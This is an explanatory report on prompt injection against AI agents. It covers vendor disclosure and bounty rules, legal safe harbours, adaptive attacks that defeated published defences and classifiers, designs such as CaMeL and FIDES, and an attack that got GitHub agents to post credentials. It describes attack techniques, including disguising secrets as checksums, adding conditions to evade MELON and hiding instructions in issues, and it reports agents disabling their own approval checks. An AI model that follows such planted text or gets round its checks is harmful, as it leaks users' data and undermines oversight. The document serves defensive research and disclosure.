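Five vendors in Piao and colleagues' survey gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI flaws. Brown and Jaycox explain that Google staff may fail to repeat an attack even with a clear report and a video. The staff then cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred attempts.

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is

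1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an attack works once in a hundred attempts, Google's staff would need 69 attempts to have an even chance of seeing it succeed, and 299 to have a 95 per cent chance.

OpenAI avoids this by requiring an attack to work at least half the time. The rule is easy to understand and spares its staff hundreds of attempts, but an attacker does not need such a high success rate. If an email works on one assistant in ten, sending it to 20 people gives an 88 per cent chance of at least one theft. The plain English prompt that Fu and colleagues tried on LeChat produced a working image address in 44 per cent of attempts, so an attack on ChatGPT with the same success rate would narrowly miss OpenAI's threshold.

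Whether an attack meets the threshold also depends on how many attempts OpenAI makes, which it did not specify in its announcement. With ten attempts, an attack that works half the time would have about a 38 per cent chance of succeeding fewer than five times. A researcher can improve the odds by refining the planted text before reporting the attack, but that means spending time making it more effective when OpenAI could already be repairing the flaw.

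### When researchers may publish

Google's terms leave researchers the most freedom. To qualify for a reward, researchers must give Google reasonable notice and time to fix the bug, but Brown and Jaycox say "we buy bugs, not silence" and that Google does not try to control what researchers disclose.

In a November 2025 policy, OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to keep a flaw private until it is fixed or sufficiently mitigated, and then to agree a disclosure date with the company. OpenAI also says it will generally not reserve a CVE for flaws on its servers, so a repair to ChatGPT's browsing tool might leave no public record unless the researcher or OpenAI writes about it.

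In its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to tell nobody else about a flaw until it confirms in writing that they may. The policy refers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines but sets no deadline for that confirmation. When Anthropic reports a flaw to another organisation, it sets the recipient a deadline. Customers don't have to install patches for Anthropic's own services, so Anthropic could arguably meet a fixed deadline more easily than many of the vendors it reports to.

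### Promises not to sue

Security testing can be illegal even when the tester means well. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act punish unauthorised access to computers. US copyright law also forbids bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works, including software. It is unsettled how these laws apply when text causes an AI assistant to misuse access it already has. Researchers who attack only their own test accounts run much less risk than those who send strangers text containing planted instructions.

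Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research into harmful behaviour by AI systems, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' terms of use and account bans.

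Vendors can reduce researchers' legal risk by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against those who keep to the rules. Piao and colleagues found such promises in 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI and 18 per cent of the others. The difference probably exists mainly because companies that address AI tend to have fuller policies in general. A safe harbour can also cover work that normally earns no reward, as OpenAI's 2024 rules did for research on model issues.

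Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research that, "in our sole determination", is a good-faith effort within its policy. Researchers may not attack other people's accounts, use a flaw more than they need to prove it, or extract or keep any data they collect. The last condition makes sense for customers' data, but researchers can't demonstrate data theft without extracting some data, so careful researchers plant an invented secret in their own account and extract it.

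The promise also applies only if researchers obey all applicable laws. Researchers most need the promise when it is unclear whether a test breaks a computer misuse law, but then it is unclear whether the promise covers the test.

HackerOne introduced a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. This addresses a gap in older promises, which cover "security vulnerabilities" and may not protect someone testing a model's behaviour. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's current policy, the fields for this safe harbour and for HackerOne's general "gold standard" safe harbour are both empty, although Anthropic had the gold standard marking on the earlier reporting programme that its bounty replaced. The empty fields do not cancel Anthropic's own promise, but researchers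 have to rely on its wording instead of the standard text.

A vendor cannot promise researchers legal protection on behalf of another company. When Invariant Labs showed that a public GitHub issue could make Claude reveal private projects, the test involved both Anthropic's assistant and GitHub's service. OpenAI requires anyone who tests MCP connections to comply with the terms of every third party involved. Testing an agent connected to five services could therefore require permission from the agent's vendor and five other companies.

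### One flaw, several vendors

Reports can be hard to route for the same reason. Under its Copilot bounty, Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. But OpenAI's safety bounty covers OpenAI's own products, and its CVE policy excludes unwanted model behaviour. If one of OpenAI's models follows planted text too readily inside Copilot, Microsoft can limit what Copilot does with the result, but only OpenAI can retrain the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on another firm's model either forward relevant reports or tell researchers which model they use and where to report its flaws.

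*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and common rules for researchers, so that vendors can reproduce and sort reports more easily. It also calls on vendors to accept reports of a wider range of flaws and to protect the people who report them. Its third proposal is shared infrastructure for sending a report to every company and organisation the flaw may affect, because an attack on one model often works on others.

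Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly asks researchers, on a small scale, to send a separate report to each affected company. This leaves the work to the researcher, who may not know which products share a weakness. Markopoulos found several assistants susceptible to invisible text in 2025. A shared system could have informed all their makers at once, along with the makers of assistants he had not tested.

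Wider sharing is a risk because more people learn of a flaw before anyone has fixed it. This matters more for prompt injection than for most software flaws because there may be no complete fix. Sharing also conflicts with confidential programmes such as Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, whose participants need permission to share their findings. A coordinator could reduce the risk by sending companies a description of how the attack works and providing the text of a working attack only when they ask for it.

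### The European duty to report

Most of these rules are voluntary, but since 11 September 2026 the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines. Manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

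The duty to report exploited flaws applies more clearly to installed agents than to hosted ones. A coding agent that runs on a programmer's computer would normally count as a product. The Act also covers a remote service if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so the servers behind an assistant's phone app could be included. An assistant that people use only through a website is generally a service rather than a product, so the Act does not cover it. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires some cloud companies to report significant incidents, but does not require them to report each exploited flaw.

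Even for a product the Act covers, the 24-hour reporting deadline starts only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, so a researcher's demonstration is not enough. EchoLeak had no known victims and would not have triggered a report. Evidence of malicious use can be hard to find when an attack consists of ordinary sentences in an email and the assistant reads the stolen files with the user's permissions.

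From 11 December 2027, the Act requires manufacturers of covered products to have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. This may matter more to researchers than its earlier provisions. In Piao and colleagues' survey, 96 vendors had neither a policy nor a contact address.

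## Defences tested against attackers who adapt, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic and Microsoft turn down some reports of prompt injection because they are already working on a broader fix. The four main kinds of fix are screening incoming text with a classifier, training the model to ignore planted instructions, asking the user to approve risky actions, and limiting what the agent can do once it has read text from an untrusted source. Classifiers and training help only if a model recognises the attack, and approval helps only if the user does. Limits on the agent work even if nobody notices the attack, but they restrict what it can do for its user.

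### The trouble with fixed attacks

From 2024, researchers often measured these defences with AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments in which an agent handles office work, Slack messages, bank payments and travel bookings. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, count 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in AgentDojo. Each test pairs a task with a goal and places the attack in something the agent has to read. Software then checks whether the agent finished the task and whether it did what the attacker wanted, so a defence cannot score well by making the agent refuse everything.

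AgentDojo came with a fixed set of attacks, though, and a defence that stops those may fail against others. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. The developers of most of these had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used adaptive attacks, which they designed for each defence and revised until they worked. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

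In their main automated attack on agents, a language model writes several candidate texts. The software plants each one in the test and runs the agent, and a second model rates from 1 to 10 how close the text came to success. The first model then writes new candidates based on a selection of earlier ones, their scores and the agent's responses.

The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it dealt with their text, but did not know whether a defence was in place. Together they beat every challenge. Human attackers succeeded in all the cases selected to compare the two methods, and the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

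The simplest defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can identify its source, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Against these defences, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the automated search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. One successful attack presented the attacker's action as a necessary step before the user's task, so repeating the user's request did not prevent it.

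Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from the outside text. A model searching for successful attacks broke the defence in 76 per cent of cases without any information about MELON, and in 95 per cent once the researchers had described MELON to it. It soon added a condition to its attacks, telling the agent to ignore the planted instructions when the agent was only summarising.

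These high rates measure what an attacker can achieve after many tries, rather than how often a single email works. In one contest task, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, compared with 0.4 per cent when MELON protected the same model.

### Classifiers

Vendors like classifiers because they can screen both incoming text and the agent's output without any change to the main model. Aim Labs got EchoLeak past Microsoft's classifier by wording its email as ordinary office correspondence, and later tests suggest that other products share this weakness.

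Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers, including Meta's PromptGuard and Google's commercial Model Armor. The automated search succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The search received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage a real attacker may lack. But the contestants, who were not told about the classifiers, also produced hundreds of successful attacks.

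Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously hostile. One described a company rule that anyone who reschedules a meeting must also delete a certain file. As with EchoLeak's email, a classifier strict enough to block such texts would also block genuine office mail.

Rahman and Kim (2026) report a better result for classifiers in *The Framing Gap*. They used a small OpenAI model only to decide whether a web page contained instructions to disclose, sign, encode or send a secret. It flagged all 80 hostile pages and no clean ones. However, its prompt listed the behaviours the attacks used, and nobody tried to write a page that would fool it, so the researchers treat the result as an upper bound.

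David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is particularly wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can endlessly reword an attack. Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are worth using against careless or unskilled attackers. Classifiers are the wrong tool to rely on for protecting private data from a determined attacker.

### Training the model to resist

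Developers can also train a model on examples of planted instructions, rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded only 2 per cent of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, but the automated search raised that to 96 per cent. StruQ, another training method, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried, often because the planted text imitated the developer's instructions.

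They compare this with earlier research on image recognition, in which training a model on a fixed collection of altered images did little to protect it from new ones. Training helped only when the training software kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and even then it protected the model only against the kinds of attack used in training.

Rahman and Kim measured how much an attack's success depends on its wording. They gave an agent an invented secret, told it to send the secret only to one trusted address and asked it to summarise a web page. The agent's tools recorded anything it tried to send without sending it. They tried ten types of openly worded attack 20 times each against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and every attempt failed.

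The researchers then disguised the same leak as a technical detail, for example by describing the secret as a checksum that every request had to include. Two of the seven disguises worked on GPT-4o in all 20 attempts, and two never worked. When the researchers made five small rewrites of the checksum page, the success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent and averaged 52 per cent.

A rule about secrecy did little to stop the disguised attacks. They succeeded 31.9 per cent of the time with the rule and 38.1 per cent without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The model seems to have treated the planted step as part of its job. A stricter rule against sending the secret "in any form" stopped all 120 attempts, but when the researchers removed that phrase and kept only a list of forbidden methods, the success rate rose to 48.8 per cent.

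Rahman and Kim also tested SecAlign, a method related to Meta's. It stopped a standard injection in all 20 attempts, but the agent still leaked the secret in 32.5 per cent of the disguised attacks. SecAlign's developers had trained it for ordinary text tasks, and Rahman and Kim applied it to an agent with tools, so the result shows that the protection did not carry over to that setting.

Inventing a working attack was much harder than adapting a page that already worked. The researchers wrote 13 pages with new pretexts, and all 130 attempts using them failed. All 48 attempts to make the ChatGPT product reveal a secret also failed, although its underlying model had revealed secrets through the programming interface. OpenAI may have used a filter, stricter instructions or a different model in the product, but the researchers could not tell which.

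### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

Recent models resist single attempts much better than GPT-4o did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios covering coding, operating a computer and calling other tools. About 3 per cent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

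If each independent attempt at an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula gives Google's chance of reproducing a reported attack. When *p* is 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Success rate of one attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
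|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest) | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the contest) | 58.9% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, and this can make the true figure lower or higher. Suppose attacks never work on half of all assistants and work 2 per cent of the time on the other half. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen assistant succeeds is only about 43 per cent.

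Repeated attempts had a much larger effect in Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat took the figures from the model's system card, the safety document Anthropic published with it in February 2026. Without safeguards, attacks on an agent operating a computer screen succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time after 200 attempts. If attempts were independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79 per cent, so some test cases were probably easy to break and others nearly impossible.

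With Anthropic's safeguards, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent. But in a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded even without safeguards. A single success rate for a model is therefore of little use without the type of agent and the number of attempts.

Learning from failures has the opposite effect, since each attempt can improve on the last. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the automated attacker's early texts all failed. It then found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that got past the defence. In Rahman and Kim's test of five checksum pages, the chance of at least one success rose from 52 per cent with one page to 82 per cent with two and 96 per cent with three. Three independent attempts at 52 per cent would have given 89 per cent. The actual figure was higher because the attacker tried a different page each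 time instead of repeating one that had failed.

In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues reported still better results for models without any added defence. None of 949 fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5 per cent did against Claude Fable 5. The researchers warn that the GPT-5.5 result does not show how the model would do against adaptive attacks.

Anthropic's coding agent resisted all 720 attempts in the July 2026 evaluation that Willison described. If those attempts were independent and typical, the result is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 170 attempts. That would be a large improvement on the models of 2024, but a company with thousands of employees receives far more than 170 outside emails a day.

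### Asking the user

Approval dialogs leave the final decision to a person. Researchers have found dialogs that hide what a tool call contains and agents that turn off their own approval requirements. Vendors can fix these flaws, but even a clear and reliable dialog depends on the user paying attention.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, warns that people who must constantly approve actions may start approving everything. He notes that even experts can make mistakes when tired, citing Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, add that an attacker can try to trick the person giving approval.

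Someone who approves 40 tool calls each working day sees about 10,000 a year. If only one is hostile, the habit of approving harmless calls can lead that person to approve it too. AgentDojo has no simulated user who could refuse an action, so results based on it do not measure how many attacks user approval would stop.

Approval is more useful if the software asks for it rarely and shows exactly what will happen. Anna can check a request to send a bank statement to an unfamiliar address, for example. To ask only about actions like this, the software must identify which ones are risky, which is one purpose of the designs that limit an agent from outside the model.

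### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one that can use tools but never receives outside text, and one that processes outside text but has no tools. CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025, builds on this idea and fixes a weakness in it.

Suppose Anna asks her assistant to send a customer's statement to the address in that customer's last email. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

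1. A planning model sees Anna's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the statement and the email, extracts the address and sends the statement.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It stores the email's text without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
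4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Since the address came from the email, it gets the email's label too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy. If the address is not one the firm trusts, it can block the message or ask Anna.

If the email also contains instructions to find the firm's bank balance, they don't affect the plan, because the planning model never receives them and the model that reads them cannot call a tool. The attacker can still make the reading model return the wrong address, which was the gap in Willison's original proposal. CaMeL's labels and checks are meant to catch this.

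Peters-Gill and colleagues call the main guarantee control-flow integrity. Outside text cannot add steps to the program, because the planning model writes the program before the agent reads any of that text. Searching for better wording, which defeated the classifiers, therefore does not help an attacker add steps. But CaMeL also needs a correct security policy. Without one, it would protect the list of steps and still send Anna's statement to the attacker.

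*The Attacker Moves Second* did not test CaMeL, although five of the paper's researchers had worked on it. Rahman and Kim tested a simple version of the split between planner and reader. None of their 80 disguised attacks succeeded, and the agent completed nine of ten harmless tasks. They point out that the attacks failed by design, because the model reading the page never held the secret. They also note that their tasks suited the method, because the plan did not depend on the page's contents.

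### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL works less well when the right next step depends on what the agent finds, because the agent can only follow paths that the planning model planned in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can change its plan after reading a result. The planning model must also be given the form of each tool's results beforehand, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to their tests.

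CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that a central agent divides among four specialised ones. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The loss may be smaller because stronger models are better at anticipating what a program will encounter.

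Some failures were hard for the central agent's program to detect. When a specialised agent could not find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as normal. These tests involved no attacker, so a company using this defence would face such failures in everyday use, even if it seldom needed the protection.

### What CaMeL leaves open

The guarantee also applies to only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with three CaMeL agents. A central agent had a database agent fetch information about job applicants and a notification agent send a summary to a colleague. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outsider as well.

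The database agent and the central agent both followed their plans. But the central agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats such requests as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model therefore treated the attacker's instruction as trusted and added the extra email. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

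They also prove that the problem is general. If any agent in a hierarchy can read untrusted data and the agents can freely build requests from earlier results, some request will let that data shape another agent's plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output, and for data and its labels.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The separate channels lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points, or by less than one point for the two strongest models. The researchers used no security policies in these tests, so the results cover the agents' plans but not every way that data could leak.

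Even with a single agent, an attacker can also sometimes influence which of a program's existing steps it takes, though they cannot add new ones. If Anna's program pays an invoice when the reading model classifies it as genuine, a wrong classification is enough to get a fake invoice paid. An attacker can also distort a summary without causing any tool call, for instance by making the reading model leave out an important message.

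Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a finding by Garby and others that CaMeL's interpreter can also fail to mark a value as untrusted when outside data determined it only indirectly, by controlling which of two program branches ran. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes some of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language made for security.

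Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. If they are too loose, data escapes, and if they are too strict, Anna has to approve harmless messages again. CaMeL's developers acknowledge both burdens and say that prompt injection is "not fully solved".

### FIDES and Meta's rule of two

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues describe, also labels data but lets the agent plan as it goes. One label records whether the data is trusted and another who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of both. If Anna and Ben may read one document, and Anna and Carla may read another, only Anna may read a summary of both.

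When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it under a name and shows the planning model only the name, so that the model's context stays trusted. If the planning model needs information about the text, a second model without tools can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no to whether an email asks for a meeting. The planning model can then choose its next action without reading the email. An attacker can still cause a false yes, but can't use a one-word answer to pass new instructions to the planning model.

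Ordinary software checks the labels before each consequential tool call. At its strictest, it refuses any call the model makes after seeing untrusted text. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The basic agent carried out 152 of the attackers' goals. FIDES allowed 21 with its checks turned off and none with them on.

The basic agent also allowed no attacks once it had the same checks, so the benefit of FIDES is mainly that it completes more tasks under those checks. Averaged across AgentDojo's four environments, the basic agent completed 84 per cent of tasks without checks and 42 per cent with them, while FIDES completed 50 per cent with them. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

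The result of zero successful attacks needs two qualifications. Costa and colleagues marked data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack appeared in that kind of field. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company labelling its own data would not know in advance which fields attackers will use. Costa and colleagues also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful, such as those that changed the wording of an answer without breaking a policy. These changes could still do harm, for example by leading an employee to pay a false invoice.

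Meta proposed a simpler guideline in autumn 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task needs all three, the agent should be subject to human supervision or another reliable check.

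The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but covers harmful actions as well as data theft. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) discussed the rule together with *The Attacker Moves Second*. The two fit well because, if no filter can reliably recognise an attack, designers have to limit in advance what an attack could do.

A developer can apply Meta's rule without building an interpreter or labelling any data. But Anna's assistant needs all three properties to answer customers' emails about their accounts, so under the rule she would have to go back to approving messages. Starting a new session may not help, because a saved memory can carry the attacker's text into it.

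### What products use

The vendors discussed so far mostly combine training and classifiers with confirmations, like Gemini's, and narrow restrictions, like Copilot's removal of certain links. None of their fixes is a full labelling system like the one in CaMeL or FIDES.

A vendor can put a classifier in front of the model in an existing assistant, but CaMeL requires the vendor to change how the assistant plans, describe every tool's output, and write policies for each customer's data. Users would also notice immediately when a task failed under CaMeL, while most would never see the attacks it prevented.

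Companies can also run an agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections it can use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that a sandbox that allows email cannot distinguish a legitimate message from one containing stolen data. CaMeL's labels can make that distinction if they are correct. The two methods therefore work well together, and a company can start with the sandbox.

### Reducing the risk or ruling it out

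David C argued in December 2025 that organisations can reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection but should not expect to eliminate it. He wrote that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. He also advised buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

On this view, monitoring is part of the defence. Attackers usually have to refine their text, as Nasr and colleagues' software did, and the failed attempts can leave traces such as rejected tool calls. A vendor that notices these traces can block the attacker before a later attempt succeeds. Calculations of an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts assume that no one is monitoring them.

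Willison, who argues for guarantees, called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed to provide strong ones, and liked that it did not rely on adding more AI. Another 2025 paper, by 11 researchers at organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, takes a similar approach. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes their aim of preventing agents "from solving arbitrary tasks", a limit they consider worthwhile for the sake of security.

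CaMeL's guarantee that an email cannot add a step to a plan is compatible with David C's view that some risk will always remain, for instance from a false summary or a badly written policy. He doubts that anyone can stop a language model from confusing instructions with data. CaMeL is designed on the assumption that the model reading the email will be fooled, so it limits what happens next. David C also recommends safeguards outside the model and cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on the subject.

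Researchers still disagree about how much useful work an agent can do under such a guarantee. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether an agent has to see the data before it can choose its actions. By their percentages, this is true of about 20 of the 97 tasks, but the share is only 5 per cent for office work and over 40 per cent for banking and Slack. Sending a statement to a known customer is easy to plan in advance. But if Anna tells her assistant to deal with whatever arrived overnight, what it needs to do depends on the emails, so it can't do the job if its design stops them from influencing the plan.

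## The dispute over fixes, advisories and publication, 2025 to 2026

Researchers report flaws privately to give the vendor time to fix them. But if a vendor can't stop its assistant from following instructions in strangers' text, privately reporting another email that hijacks it is less clearly useful. From 2025, researchers and vendors argued publicly about the value of such reports and what users should be told afterwards.

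### Treating injections like malware

In April 2025 Michael Bargury, who had demonstrated attacks on Copilot at Black Hat, argued against privately reporting every successful prompt injection. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he wrote that blocking one wording does little for users because another will turn up, often the same day, and that calling the flaw "fixed" gives defenders a false sense of security.

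Bargury compares injections to malware. Any general-purpose computer can run a malicious program, so researchers who find a new one don't report it to Microsoft or Apple as a vulnerability. They quickly share its hash, a short code calculated from the file that lets other people's scanners recognise it. In his view, a successful injection demonstrates a risk the vendor took when it decided how much power to give the agent, and customers need to see such demonstrations before they can decide whether to accept that risk.

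He would reserve private disclosure for flaws in an agent's architecture, where a vendor may have made a dangerous choice without realising it. In Anna's case, a researcher would publish the wording of the stranger's email but tell the vendor privately that the chat window loads images from any address.

The comparison with malware has a weakness. A malware hash helps defenders without showing attackers how the program works. The hash of an email stops matching as soon as the attacker changes a word, so researchers would have to publish the text itself, which attackers can also use. Companies can add a malware hash to their own scanners, but only the vendor can update the classifier inside a hosted assistant. Published examples would still help people who train classifiers. Aim Labs blamed Microsoft's failure to catch EchoLeak on a shortage of realistic examples.

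Newer models have also made working injections harder to find, as the low success rates in Gray Swan's contest suggest. Bargury is still right that a determined attacker will find another wording, but publishing a working one now saves attackers more effort than it did in April 2025.

### Telling the vendor first

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue for private reporting in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. They propose a disclosure system like the one cybersecurity already has.

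The vendors and Bargury seem to mean different things by a fix. A vendor can train its model or classifier to resist a reported technique, which is a fix in the sense that it stops that technique. Bargury objects that the underlying risk remains, which can be true even when the technique no longer works.

In September 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how to adapt ordinary disclosure. The "bypasses" in the title of AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* are ways around the safeguards meant to prevent misuse of a model. Professional Security reports that the two agencies drew up principles for bounty and disclosure programmes, based partly on AISI's experience of judging an earlier Gray Swan contest.

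Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the advice. Before opening a programme, a vendor should look for and deal with weaknesses itself. It should define clearly what counts as success, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique identifier. The agencies warn that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that a programme does not in itself make a model safer.

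They left several questions open, including how public such programmes should be, how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used. Severity is especially hard to judge for prompt injection, because a sentence that is harmless in a chatbot without tools could make an email agent leak the contents of a mailbox.

Vendors often respond that an attack works but exploits a risk they have accepted as part of the design. Google, for instance, lists two weaknesses in Antigravity as known issues. This response can be reasonable, since an agent that runs commands for its user can always run a harmful one. Bargury agrees that the risk is a design choice, but concludes that the public should hear about it. A vendor that doesn't plan to remove a risk doesn't need time to fix it before the public learns of it.

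### The same weakness in three GitHub agents

Many projects on GitHub let anyone open an issue or propose a change (a pull request). GitHub Actions can run jobs automatically when someone does, and some projects use it to run an AI agent that reviews the change or responds to the issue. The agent needs credentials, such as the key for its language model, so maintainers store them where the job can use them.

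*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) shows that this arrangement combines strangers' text, powerful tools and the project's credentials. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, first found the weakness in an Anthropic agent, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to confirm it in agents from Google and GitHub. The attacker needs no outside server, because the instructions and the stolen credentials both travel through GitHub.

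Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied each pull request's title straight into the prompt, and its agent could run commands on the machine that held the credentials. An attacker could therefore write a title that made Claude find the credentials and post them publicly as a supposed security finding. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), the attacker could then replace the title with an innocent one and delete Claude's comment.

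Google's Gemini CLI Action responds to issues. The researchers wrote comments that imitated a trusted part of the prompt, and the agent published its own API key.

GitHub's Copilot Agent was a harder target. It had a filter to keep credentials away from the agent's commands, a scanner to catch any credentials in its work, and a firewall to limit its network connections. Guan hid instructions in part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display, so a maintainer could assign the issue to Copilot without seeing them. The filter missed some copies of the credentials, and the scanner recognised them only in their usual form. The firewall had to let the agent upload its work to GitHub, where the attacker could read it.

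The attacks on Claude and Gemini could begin as soon as a stranger posted. But by default, GitHub withholds credentials from jobs triggered by pull requests from outsiders' copies of a project, so the attack on Claude mainly threatens projects that have changed that default. Guan says such projects exist but doesn't estimate how many.

| Company | Payment | What it changed | Its position |
|---|---|---|---|
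| Anthropic | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | The tool is not designed to withstand prompt injection |
| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the prompt | Accepted the report |
| GitHub | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions | A known architectural limitation |

Guan reported the Claude flaw in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could steal credentials. After he showed that it could, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. It paid the $100 in November. GitHub first closed his report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then examined Copilot's code and showed that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026.

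Anthropic now warns maintainers to use the tool only on pull requests they trust, and to require approval before it runs on an outsider's. This is sensible, but an automatic security review is most useful for changes from strangers. Guan recommends giving each agent only the tools and credentials its job requires. None of the three companies reported doing this. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports his view that Google's change left the agent's tools as they were. He also thinks the attack on Claude would still work in principle, although he had not tried a full bypass of Anthropic's fix.

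### Users who never hear of a fix

None of the three companies issued a CVE or a public advisory, and none answered Lyons's questions about this. Guan told her he knew "for sure" that some users had pinned a vulnerable version.

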